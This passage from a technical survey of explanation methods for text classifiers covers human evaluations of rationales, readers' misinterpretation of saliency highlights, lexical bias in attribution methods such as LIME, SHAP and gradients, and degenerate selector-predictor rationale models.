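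Thirty university students inferred the sentiment of 50 film reviews from ten keywords each. They did this separately for AIM, L2X and LIME, without knowing which method had produced the keywords. Their accuracy was 90.10% with AIM, 83.03% with L2X and 84.13% with LIME, again excluding "neutral" answers. The gap between L2X and LIME is about half a review in 50, so the study doesn't show that either is better. AIM's lead is larger, although 50 reviews is a small sample. Vo and colleagues shuffled the reviews for each method but don't report varying the order of the methods, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

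One set of keywords from the survey was "bad, poorly, total, saving, needless, whatever, far, not, not, only". A reader can easily guess that this review is negative but can't tell what either "not" referred to.

### Purity and brevity

Human studies are slow and expensive, so Vo and colleagues also used two automatic measures. Purity is the share of stop words and punctuation marks among the selected tokens, so lower is better despite the name. Brevity is the number of groups that remain after merging repeated words and words with related meanings in the dictionary database WordNet, and lower is again better. The table compares both measures with the students' accuracy. The last column is the share of reviews for which the classifier made the same prediction from the ten words as from the full text.

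| Method | Students' accuracy | Purity (lower is better) | Brevity (lower is better) | Same prediction from ten words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM | 90.10% | 8.22% | 2.48 | 99.62% |
| L2X | 83.03% | 12.89% | 2.51 | 84.80% |
| LIME | 84.13% | 36.55% | 7.73 | 79.00% |

Purity did not predict how often the students guessed correctly. Nearly four of LIME's ten words were stop words or punctuation, compared with just over one of L2X's, but the students were about equally accurate with both. This may be partly because the accuracy figures exclude "neutral" answers. A few clear words may also be enough for film reviews, and people may ignore the rest. LIME also had the worst purity of five methods on the two other datasets, with 38% on social media posts that may contain hate speech and 29% on news articles, compared with 20% and 4% for AIM.

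Purity depends on the length of the rationale. L2X scored 11% with five words and 19% with twenty, so scores for different lengths are not comparable. Purity's treatment of negation is a more serious problem. Vo and colleagues took their stop words from NLTK, a programming library whose English list includes "not", so a rationale with "not" and "bored" gets a worse score than one with "bored" alone, although "bored" alone would lead a reader to the wrong label.

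Explanations score better on brevity when they repeat words. For one negative review, AIM selected "worst" three times, which counts as a single group. LIME never repeats a word, and Vo and colleagues name this as the main reason for its poor brevity. But "worst, worst, worst" is not obviously easier to understand than three different complaints. The groups also seem very broad. AIM's keywords for a positive review were "enjoyed, great, emma, emma, definitely, pleasant, reservation, good, twists, and", which few people would sort into two or three meanings.

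### Passages against scattered words

Jain and colleagues measured how well people could infer labels from rationales and how easy the rationales were to read, using 100 film reviews and 100 examples from MultiRC, where the labels are true and false. Three Mechanical Turk workers saw each rationale, chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated from 1 to 5 how easy the text was to read and understand. The rationales came from human annotators, random selection, the selector-predictor model of Lei and colleagues, and FRESH. All but the human rationales had a contiguous version, which is one unbroken passage, and a scattered version.

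| Rationale | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: ease of reading | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: ease of reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| Random, contiguous | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, contiguous | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
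| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |

People found the contiguous version easier to read in every comparison. The difference was small for FRESH on film reviews (3.88 versus 3.63) and more than a point in most other comparisons.

However, a passage can be rated highly without being a good explanation. Random passages from film reviews scored 3.80, almost the same as passages that people had marked as reasons. The raters were judging whether the text read well, and any unbroken piece of a review does. The random passages also led to the right label 84% of the time. Each was 30% of the review's text, over 200 tokens on average, so it could easily contain an opinion by chance.

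On MultiRC, the contiguous rationales from Lei and colleagues' model were much easier to read than the scattered ones. People who saw the contiguous rationales chose the correct label less often (57% against 66%) but were more confident (2.90 against 2.45). With 100 examples, the nine-point gap could be chance, so this is weak evidence that the contiguous rationales misled anyone, but there is also no sign that they helped people choose correctly.

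These results apply to fairly long rationales. A scattered selection of 200 tokens still contains many phrases, but a list of ten keywords may not.

### Does contiguity cost faithfulness?

If people prefer passages, explanations can be required to use them, but this restricts which words can be selected. In the invented review, the top three words have a total attribution score of 0.51. The best three-word span, "acting is superb", totals only 0.31 because it includes "is" and leaves out "never". No span of k tokens can have a higher total than the top k tokens, but it may still do better on comprehensiveness or sufficiency, because adding up separate scores ignores how words work together.

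Jain and colleagues expected a trade-off between the coherence of passages and the accuracy of a classifier trained on them, but their results for FRESH are mixed. When they scored tokens by gradients, contiguous rationales gave higher F1 scores than scattered ones on four of five datasets. The largest difference was on reports of clinical trials (0.67 against 0.62). When they used attention scores, contiguous rationales gave a higher F1 score on one dataset, the same on two, and a lower one on two, by at most 0.03. For Lei and colleagues' model, scattered rationales were better on four of five datasets, by up to 0.05.

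So requiring contiguous extracts needn't reduce accuracy much. But these figures measure how much a new classifier can learn from the extracts, not how faithful they are, since both versions are faithful to FRESH's final classifier by design. To compare faithfulness for an existing classifier, researchers would have to measure the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of a span against those of the same number of scattered tokens. Chrysostomou and Aletras's selection method makes a similar comparison for each text, but its only criterion is faithfulness, so it can still produce a scattered rationale where a reader would prefer a passage.

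*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a method for explaining existing classifiers that is meant to be faithful and to agree with human rationales. The rationales should be short and consist of consecutive fragments instead of single words. This is a sensible compromise, since several short fragments could include both "acting is superb" and "never bored".

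### How readers misread highlights

Showing the words in their sentence, with stronger colours for higher scores, preserves their context. But Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that readers don't interpret the colours literally.

In Schuff and colleagues' first study, 50 Mechanical Turk workers saw 150 short sentences from English reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a sentiment classifier. The colours were random and no real classifier was involved, so any systematic effect other than that of colour must come from the reader. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings to separate the effect of colour from those of other properties.

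Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But for the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences. They were higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning, which suggests that people confused what mattered to the classifier with what would have mattered to them. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3, explaining that it was unclear why a full stop would be important, and so would have dismissed a faithful explanation if the classifier relied on punctuation.

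A second study used German sentences and a fact-checking task, and a third used real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, sentence length in the first two, and word frequency only in the third. Schuff and colleagues also found that replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length, and that adjusting the colours reduced a drift in the ratings during the experiment.

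The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate words in Wikipedia sentences in the same way. For example, they expected the colour of "New" to affect how important "York" seems in "New York", where an attribution method scores the two words separately.

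With random colours, the colours of neighbouring words affected how important people rated a word. If the left neighbour belonged to the same phrase and the rated word had a medium colour, the rating moved towards the neighbour's colour, so a dark "New" made "York" seem more important. If the two words did not form a phrase, the rating moved away from the neighbour's colour. With SHAP scores from a real model, neighbours also affected the ratings, but within phrases the effect came from the word on the right, and its direction depended on how strong the rated word's own colour was.

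The evidence for some of these patterns is thin. In the experiment with random colours, two of the three significant effects only just passed the usual threshold, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a proof that such effects exist in one common setting. They question whether developers should keep presenting explanations word by word, though their results don't establish that phrases would work better. The results do show that a person may misunderstand a score even when it is displayed accurately.

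### Three ways to use an explanation

People rarely need an explanation in order to guess a label, because the classifier already provides one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, therefore tested three more specific uses:

- **Finding the worse classifier.** People saw a text with the highlights from two classifiers that had predicted the same label, and chose the more reasonable one. One classifier was clearly better, with F1 scores of 0.90 against 0.81 on product reviews and 0.94 against 0.85 on scientific abstracts.
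- **Justifying a prediction.** People saw only the top three pieces of evidence for a confident prediction and guessed the label.
- **Checking an uncertain prediction.** People saw evidence for and against a prediction, together with the classifier's probabilities but without the text, and guessed the true label.

The texts were positive or negative Amazon reviews and abstracts from computer science, mathematics or physics. Each task used 100 texts from each dataset, and the classifiers had mislabelled half of them. A correct answer scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a wrong answer scored −1 if confident and −0.5 if unsure. In all, 367 Mechanical Turk workers judged the reviews, and 121 people with degrees in relevant subjects judged the abstracts.

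The study compared nine explanation methods, which select either single words or phrases of two to four words. In the table, LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a classifier's output back through its layers to the input words. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find the phrases that most influence a label. Each cell gives the average score for reviews, then for abstracts.

| Method | Finding the worse classifier | Justifying a prediction | Checking an uncertain prediction |
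| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

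LIME was the best method for justifying predictions, even though it showed only three single words, so well-chosen keywords can be very effective. Context helps a lot when the words are less informative. LRP did better with phrases than with words on both datasets, and on abstracts even random phrases scored slightly higher than the words LRP chose. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing LRP's words with their context.

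But LIME scored close to zero on the other tasks. For product reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlights at showing which classifier was worse. Phrases from LRP helped somewhat with abstracts, scoring 0.24 when both classifiers had predicted correctly. People also reacted to superficial features. They tended to prefer the classifier with more highlights, and some marked down highlights that ran across the end of a sentence.

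In the third task, people mostly agreed with the classifier. All methods scored between 0.47 and 0.60 on reviews with correct predictions, and between −0.40 and −0.55 on reviews with wrong ones. Random words scored within the same ranges, at 0.53 and −0.43. The explanations therefore did little to help people notice mistakes, and the displayed prediction probably influenced them more than the evidence did.

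### Why a correct guess does not show faithfulness

A person who infers a label from keywords uses their own knowledge of language. "Superb" suggests a positive review whether or not the classifier used it. An explainer that selects "superb" for the imaginary classifier that relies on "acting" would do well in a guessing test, even though it gives the wrong reason for the classifier's prediction.

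The label people have to match also matters. Jain and colleagues counted agreement with the true label, so their test measures how much the rationale reveals about the text. Vo and colleagues used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a student who recognised the reviewer's opinion would always agree with the classifier. Chen and colleagues compared people's answers with the classifier's predictions, but the classifier was right on 90% of the test reviews. Someone who always recognised the reviewer's opinion would match about 90% of the predictions without learning anything about the classifier, so 84.4% agreement is not evidence that the keywords revealed how it worked.

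Texts with wrong predictions are more informative. When Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to guess the label of reviews that the classifier had confidently got wrong, LIME scored 0.64, meaning its words usually led people to the classifier's mistaken label. The words conveyed the prediction and not just the opinion in the review, but the classifier need not have used them. Many product reviews mention both good and bad points, so a method that only looked for words matching the predicted label could find convincing evidence for either label.

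A rationale can be faithful even if people guess the wrong label from it. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" to predict "Atheism". A faithful rationale would show those words, but people would be unlikely to guess "Atheism" from them.

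## Do attribution methods favour frequent or generic words?

Ribeiro and colleagues traced "Posting" and "Host" to the training data, so that strange rationale reflected what the classifier had learned. Most cases are less clear. In the student survey by Vo and colleagues, for example, LIME's keywords included many stop words and punctuation marks. The classifier may have used those tokens, or LIME may have a lexical bias, a systematic preference for certain token types regardless of what the classifier uses.

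### Frequency, word class and topic

A token can be generic because it is frequent, because it is a function word or punctuation mark with little meaning of its own, or because it is a topic word that all classes share, such as "film" in film reviews.

These properties only partly overlap. "The" is a frequent function word, while "whereas" and the semicolon are fairly rare. "Film" has a clear meaning and is frequent in film reviews, but it doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film. A study that counts stop words therefore misses "film", and its results may not apply to frequent words in general. Frequency also depends on the corpus. Two corpora matter for a classifier built on a pretrained model such as BERT, the huge collection of general text used for pretraining and the much smaller set of labelled texts.

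### Why raw counts mislead

A list of the words an attribution method selects most often can make the method seem to favour meaningless topic words when it does not. Suppose a method marks the top tenth of the tokens in each of 1,000 film reviews. "Film" occurs once in each of 600 reviews, and the method selects it in 10% of them, or 60 times. "Dreadful" occurs once in each of 20 reviews, and the method selects it in 90% of them, or 18 times. "Film" ranks far higher on the list, but picking a tenth of the tokens at random would also select it about 60 times and would select "dreadful" only about twice. The method therefore strongly favours "dreadful" and does not favour "film".

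The problem affects current work too. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that process whole documents, takes the 1% of words with the highest attribution in each document and counts which are most common in each class. Stop words dominate every class. *DocXEval* acknowledges that this may largely reflect how often stop words appear in the data, although some may also be real clues to a document's structure. Counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

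The obvious correction is to divide a word's score by its frequency. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, do this to rank keywords for a whole corpus. They add up a word's attention weights over all documents with a given predicted label, then divide by the word's total frequency in the training data plus a constant. The division reduces the influence of stop words and punctuation, and the constant keeps words that occur only once or twice from reaching the top by luck.

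The ranking depends on how large the constant is relative to the corpus. Shi and colleagues used 1,000 in one experiment. With selections in place of attention weights, that value would again rank "film" above "dreadful" in the invented corpus, with 60/1,600 = 0.038 against 18/1,020 = 0.018. In a corpus forty times as large, about the size of their training set of film reviews, "dreadful" would score much higher than "film", with 720/1,800 = 0.40 against 2,400/25,000 = 0.10.

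### Which word classes do the methods select?

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared the share of each part of speech among important words with its share among all the words in the test texts. They trained several types of classifier on three tasks: predicting the sentiment of Yelp reviews, predicting the sentiment of SST sentences, and telling genuine TripAdvisor reviews from invented ones. For each classifier, they took the most important words according to LIME, SHAP and a built-in measure, such as the coefficients of a linear model or the attention weights of a neural network.

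Determiners such as "the" and "a" were under-represented among the important words in all cases. Since these are among the most frequent English words, this is evidence against a simple preference for frequent words. However, LIME and SHAP generally selected a mix of word classes closer to the background mix than the built-in measures did, with some exceptions for the neural networks. Random selection would match the background, so LIME and SHAP may be adding noise. The built-in measures may instead be too selective, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

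One Yelp review in the study shows how hard it is to tell whether generic words in an explanation come from the attribution method or the classifier. For XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, the ten most important words by the built-in measure included "is", "can", "at", "to" and "and". This measure records how much the trees reduced their training error by splitting on a word, so the trees do use these function words. It was therefore reasonable for LIME to list "can", "at", "to" and "and" for XGBoost too.

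In explaining a linear classifier's prediction for a review, LIME listed "the", "be", "and" and "you", although none of them was among the ten words with the largest coefficients. Repetition, rather than lexical bias, may explain why it listed "the". The word occurs four times in the review, and LIME gives all four occurrences a single score. If the classifier counts occurrences, that score may be high because it combines four small effects. LIME can therefore rank a word highly because it is frequent within the text, without misrepresenting the classifier.

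In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) applied six attribution methods to one classifier, a smaller version of BERT trained on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI. The methods were LIME, Partition SHAP (a version of SHAP), the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input embedding. For each sentence pair, they took the four tokens with the highest scores.

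Punctuation marks made up about 10% of the tokens selected by integrated gradients and both multiplied versions. The other three methods and people selected fewer. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens also compared stop words and parts of speech, and the first three methods differed significantly from the other methods and from people in 25 of 36 tests. Neither group showed significant differences within itself.

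They argue that the preference for punctuation comes from the methods, because nearly every input consists of two sentences with a full stop each, so a full stop is very unlikely to reveal the label. However, two full stops make up about 8% of an average input of 24 tokens, so a random selection would contain nearly as much punctuation as these three methods selected. The three methods therefore hardly favour punctuation, whereas the others avoid it.

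The results for determiners look similar. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens examined 1,963 two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", in which the plain gradient and gradient times input had each selected at least one word. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 phrases. Gradient times input selected the determiner in 899 of those 1,951, which is closer to no preference than to a preference for determiners. Under at least one rule for choosing the number of tokens, integrated gradients and gradient times input often agreed no better with other methods than with a random reshuffling of their own scores.

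All six methods explained the same classifier, so the differences between them must come from the methods, but these differences don't show which methods are right. A full stop that appears in every input can't distinguish the labels, but removing it may still change the output. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens suggest that some methods may instead find the approximate location of an important word and give its score to a neighbouring full stop.

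### Why stop words can receive high SHAP scores

In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested common beliefs about explanations by turning them into rules and checking how often each rule held. One belief is that a sentiment classifier ignores stop words. They examined SHAP scores for a RoBERTa classifier on SST, scaled so that the largest score in the test set had an absolute value of 1. Only 64% of stop words, including punctuation, scored between −0.05 and 0.05, the range they counted as negligible. To cover about 90% of them, the range had to extend from −0.07 to 0.12 on average.

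According to Zhou and colleagues, the range leans positive because sentences often become ungrammatical when SHAP hides a stop word, and the classifier gave more negative predictions for ungrammatical sentences. For example, suppose the classifier gives "The acting is superb" a positive probability of 0.95, but 0.90 without "is". The difference counts in favour of "is", so a word with no sentiment receives a positive score.

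Both the classifier and the method contribute to this score. The classifier does react to broken grammar, but SHAP breaks the grammar by hiding stop words, which almost every real review contains. A user who sees "is" in a rationale is also unlikely to read it as a sign that the sentence was grammatical. The effect should also depend on the label. If hiding stop words makes predictions more negative, those words will tend to look like evidence for a positive label and against a negative one.

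Zhou and colleagues also looked at words without sentiment that are not stop words, such as "movie" and "get". This is the closest the study comes to a test of shared topic words. Ninety percent of them scored between −0.15 and 0.15, a wider range than the average for stop words. Some of these scores may be justified, since a neutral word can be decisive in context. For example, "same" scored −0.82 in "They felt like the same movie to me".

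Their other experiment used LIME on a BERT classifier that decides whether two questions have the same meaning. Almost all the questions end in a question mark, but 90% of the scores for these marks were between −0.04 and 0.03 when the classifier judged the meanings different, and between −0.07 and 0.06 when it judged them the same. So LIME does not automatically give frequent tokens high scores.

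### Classifiers with nothing to learn

With real texts, it is hard to know which words a classifier should use. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, avoided this problem by training classifiers on meaningless texts with random labels. They built three datasets, each with 8,000 texts for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Every text had 20 tokens in random order. The first dataset used only "table", "the" and the full stop, and the second used only full stops and commas. In the third, each text was a different ordering of the same 20 punctuation marks.

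Kamp, Bakker and Blok trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model with a different design, ten times each on every dataset, using different random seeds. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level. They then applied the six methods of the 2024 study and recorded the top-scoring token for every test text. Because the data had no pattern to learn and there were thousands of explanations to average over, an unbiased method should select each token type and each position about equally often.

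Their three measures use the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that have nothing in common. If a method chose the full stop 60% of the time and the comma 40%, its distance from an even split would be about 0.09. With P for the distribution of a method's choices over all ten runs and U for an even distribution, the measures are:

Bias-agg = JS(P, U)

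Bias-attr = average of JS(P, P′), where P′ is the distribution for each of the other five methods

Bias-cons = average of JS(Pₐ, P_b) over the 45 pairs of runs a and b

Bias-agg measures how uneven a method's choices are overall, and Bias-attr measures how far they differ from those of other methods. Bias-cons measures how much the choices change with the random seed, so a low value means they are consistent. The table shows Bias-agg for token types, with BERT first and ModernBERT second. The values are best compared within a column because the datasets have different numbers of token types.

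| Method | "table", "the", full stop | Full stop, comma | Many punctuation marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partition SHAP | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| Gradient | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
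| Integrated gradients × input | 0.12 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| Average | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.29 |

Lexical bias depends on both the attribution method and the model. For ModernBERT on the first dataset, it was 0.03 with Partition SHAP and 0.30 with the gradient. For BERT on the same dataset, it was only 0.04 with the gradient. ModernBERT is the newer model, but its average lexical bias was higher than BERT's on all three datasets.

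ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets. Its average Bias-agg was 0.15, 0.31 and 0.06, against 0.21, 0.31 and 0.30 for BERT. Kamp, Bakker and Blok describe this as a trade-off between the two types of bias, though two models are not much evidence for one.

A low lexical value does not always mean that a method is unbiased. The gradient had the lowest value in the table, 0.01, for ModernBERT on full stops and commas. But its position bias there was 0.66, the highest in the study, because it strongly favoured the first token. The first token is a full stop about as often as a comma, so the method showed almost no preference between the two, even though it ignored almost everything else in the text.

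The seeds also had a large effect. The average lexical Bias-cons was 0.19 for BERT and 0.23 for ModernBERT, while the average Bias-agg over the three datasets was about 0.09 and 0.17. Runs with different seeds therefore differed more from each other than their combined choices differed from an even distribution. One run might favour "the" and another the full stop, and these preferences would partly cancel out when combined. A simulation with random choices produced much smaller differences between runs, so chance in the selection of tokens doesn't explain the observed differences.

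The gradient was the outlier on Bias-attr in five of six combinations of dataset and model for positions, and in three for token types. The method that differed most from the others also had the highest Bias-agg in all six combinations for positions and in four for token types. Kamp, Bakker and Blok cautiously take this as a sign that an unusual explanation is more likely to be biased. But part of the link follows from how the measures are defined, because if most methods choose fairly evenly, a method that is far from an even distribution will also be far from the other methods.

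### Is it the method or the model?

Kamp, Bakker and Blok expect the bias in their experiments to come from the method, not the model, because the labels gave the models nothing to learn. This goes too far, because a classifier with chance-level accuracy can still depend on particular tokens. If its random starting weights make it predict the first label whenever a text has many full stops, it will be right half the time, and a rationale that shows a full stop will be faithful. The strong influence of the seed fits this explanation, because changing the seed changes the trained classifier but not the method. Their title, which calls the bias a product, describes the results better.

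Differences between methods on the same classifier are safer evidence about the methods, but the experiment doesn't reveal which method was faithful. Kamp, Bakker and Blok tried sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the dataset with many punctuation marks, to see whether the scores would expose the gradient as the most biased method. They did not. Sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00 for every combination of method and model, and comprehensiveness between 0.00 and 0.01. The gradient scored about zero on both, much like the rest. (The paper's text swaps the definitions of the two metrics, but its formulas are the usual ones.)

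The scores are probably near zero because the classifiers had learned nothing that would make one token in 20 important. The choice of label may also be a simpler explanation. The paper describes measuring the probability of the true label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted label. If the true labels are random, a fall in one label's probability counts as a loss in about half the texts and as a gain in the other half, so the average would be close to zero even if removing a token changed the predictions a lot. Kamp, Bakker and Blok suggest checking models for near-zero scores, as a sign that they have found no pattern to exploit.

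They then turned to a task that the classifiers could learn, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text combined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and each set of three appeared in all six possible orders. There were 5,400 texts for training and 600 for testing. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98. They measured only which of the three sentences contained the top token. In BERT's explanations, this was slightly more often the last sentence, especially for non-causal texts, while ModernBERT's explanations were mostly more even.

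Their remarks about individual words in this task are informal. For BERT, LIME mostly selected causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients selected some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate" and "regime". Function words and punctuation were more common in explanations for non-causal texts. This makes sense, because a classifier may label a text non-causal when it finds no causal words, and an explanation can't highlight missing words. A procedure that always returns the top token may then return a word like "the" because the text contains nothing more informative.

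### Odd words that the classifier may really use

A strange keyword can also point to a real fault in the classifier. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to sort news articles into business, entertainment, sports, health and technology. The top keywords for business were, in order, "inc", "corp", "boston" and "massachusetts". They checked the data and found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. Similarly, in their corpus of film reviews, the top two keywords for a positive review were "8" and "7", because reviewers had written their ratings into the text.

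Raw frequency alone can't explain why these words rank so high, since Shi and colleagues had divided by it, and the origin of the articles explains why a classifier would learn "boston". But the scores come from attention weights, and nobody removed the word to see whether the prediction changed. Shi and colleagues built a simple classifier from the keyword scores, and it agreed with their BERT classifiers on about 84% of the news articles. As with L2X, though, words can predict the output without having contributed to it. Replacing "boston" with the name of another city would be a more direct test.

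One case in *DocXEval* is harder to judge. "December" and "31" were among the most common top words for a class of documents, along with "Company" and "Financial". *DocXEval* describes the date as not directly relevant to the class, but many companies end their financial year on 31 December, so a classifier could well have learned to use it.

Filtering function words, numbers or place names out of rationales would make them easier to read, but it would also hide the ratings in the film reviews, "boston" in the news articles and the function words that XGBoost relied on.

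The model itself can also favour frequent words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which rate language models' answers by how good people would find them, and found that more frequent English words tended to receive higher scores. The relationship was significant for all ten models with a prompt about the "best" thing, for eight with "greatest" and for seven with "worst". The paper suggests that the preference may come from the pretrained models on which reward models are built. These results did not involve an attribution method, so a faithful explanation of such a model might have to show that common words raised the score.

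### Does frequency matter on its own?

None of these experiments isolates frequency. Kamp, Bakker and Blok test lexical preference, and in their third dataset every punctuation mark occurs equally often, so frequency in the training texts can't explain why a method prefers one mark to another. Frequency in the pretraining data might, but they did not examine this. Zhou and colleagues recorded the frequency of every word but did not use it in any of their rules. The studies of word classes can't separate frequency from grammar, because determiners and full stops are both generic and extremely common.

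*Towards Explainability in NLP* (2022) comes closer to answering the question. For each part of speech, it compares the training-data frequency of the 30% of words with the highest importance scores with that of all words. Separating the parts of speech removes some of the influence of grammar. The important words were often rarer on average, but the results varied between datasets and models, and the medians hardly differed, so the paper concludes that the relationship is uncertain. It also doesn't establish how much the classifiers relied on the words, and rare words may simply be more informative.

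*TAME* (2026) controls for rarity better, though it studies a different question, which is what tokens in medical training examples cause a language model to misbehave more widely. Attribution scores had a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal, a measure of how improbable a token was under the original model. Tokens that expressed unjustified certainty had high scores, but possibly because they were hard to predict. *TAME* therefore divided the tokens into five groups by surprisal and repeated the comparison within each group.

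For the Llama model, tokens expressing certainty were over-represented among the high scores in all five groups, by a factor of 1.03 to 2.18. Medical terms, the shared topic words of this dataset, were under-represented in all five. Surprisal differs from frequency because it depends on context, but the same design would work with frequency.

A short search found no study of text classifiers that compares attribution scores for frequent and rare words of the same word class when those words are known to influence the prediction equally. In such a comparison, any difference in scores would have to come from the attribution method.

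## Why do trained rationale models sometimes select punctuation and filler words?

Attribution methods explain a classifier that already exists, so a full stop in one of their rationales comes either from the classifier or from the method. Selector-predictor models can produce the same odd rationales because their two modules train together, and a full stop can acquire a meaning that it doesn't have in English. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) called this failure degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and illustrated it with a toy example.

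### A code of first and last words

In the example, every text belongs to one of two classes, say positive and negative, and the full text is always enough to tell which. The selector passes on the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor receives that word in its original position, with blanks for the rest. For the positive review with the thin plot and the superb acting, it would receive a row of blanks and then "bored". For a negative review that begins with "The", it would receive "The" followed by blanks.

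The predictor only has to learn that a word at the beginning means negative and a word at the end means positive. It is always right, even though "bored" on its own would suggest the opposite label to a reader. This solution does very well on Lei and colleagues' training objective because the predictions are accurate and each rationale is a single word.

However, the selector can pick the correct position only if it has already predicted the label from the full text. The selector therefore does the classification, and the rationale only transmits the result. Yu and colleagues argue that any model of this kind can degenerate if its selector is powerful enough to predict the label. Good accuracy on new texts doesn't rule this out, since the selector has access to those full texts too.

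In one beer review, the writer complained about the appearance of a cloudy beer full of sediment. Lei and colleagues' model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". Yu and colleagues also tried an "introspective" selector, which first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that label as an extra input when choosing words. It selected ". looks", "no" and "no". They designed this selector to find relevant clues better, but they acknowledge that giving it the label makes degeneration worse. A selector that already has the label only needs a way to pass it on, such as selecting a full stop for positive and a comma for negative.

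### How selection creates a correlation

No one programs the two modules to use a shared code, so it must arise from something in their training. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the selection itself can create a correlation that is not in the dataset.

Suppose 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop in a review doesn't help predict its label. But the selector starts with random weights, and by chance it might choose a full stop from 600 of the positive reviews and 400 of the negative ones. Then 60% of the rationales with a full stop come from positive reviews, so the predictor learns to favour "positive" when a rationale contains one. This rewards the selector for choosing more full stops from positive reviews and fewer from negative ones. Once the numbers reach 900 and 100, a full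 stop in the rationale predicts the label with 90% accuracy.

A token pattern T can be independent of the label Y in the dataset, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y), but P(Y | T, g) can still differ from P(Y) when a particular selector g chooses the tokens. Liu, Niu and colleagues show a positive beer review from which the selector chose only a full stop, though they say they cherry-picked this example.

Liu, Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment on beer reviews rated for aroma. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review but didn't reward it for accurate predictions, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on those tokens still reached about 95% accuracy, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. To check whether the tokens happened to contain real opinions, they gave the same tokens to the predictor trained on full reviews. Its accuracy was only about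 58%, when guessing would give 50%.

The 95% figure is for the training reviews, and the predictor did not generalise well to the validation reviews. A tenth of an average review is about 14 tokens, enough to identify most reviews individually, so the predictor may have memorised their labels. The 58% may also be somewhat too low, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. The experiment is good evidence that a predictor can fit meaningless rationales and so give the selector misleading feedback, but weaker evidence for a lasting correlation, like the one with the full stops, that would also hold for new reviews.

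### How early choices lock in

A rationale can also be poor without any code. At the start of training, the selector passes on more or less arbitrary tokens, and the predictor learns from them. If the predictor gets good at handling those tokens, it may do worse with a better rationale because it has not trained on one. Training then does not push the selector to change its choices. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2025) calls this interlocking, a poor equilibrium that arises when one module dominates the other.

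In *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain the problem by splitting the training loss into two parts:

H_c(Y, Ŷ | Z) = H(Y | Z) + D( P(Y | Z) ‖ P(Ŷ | Z) )

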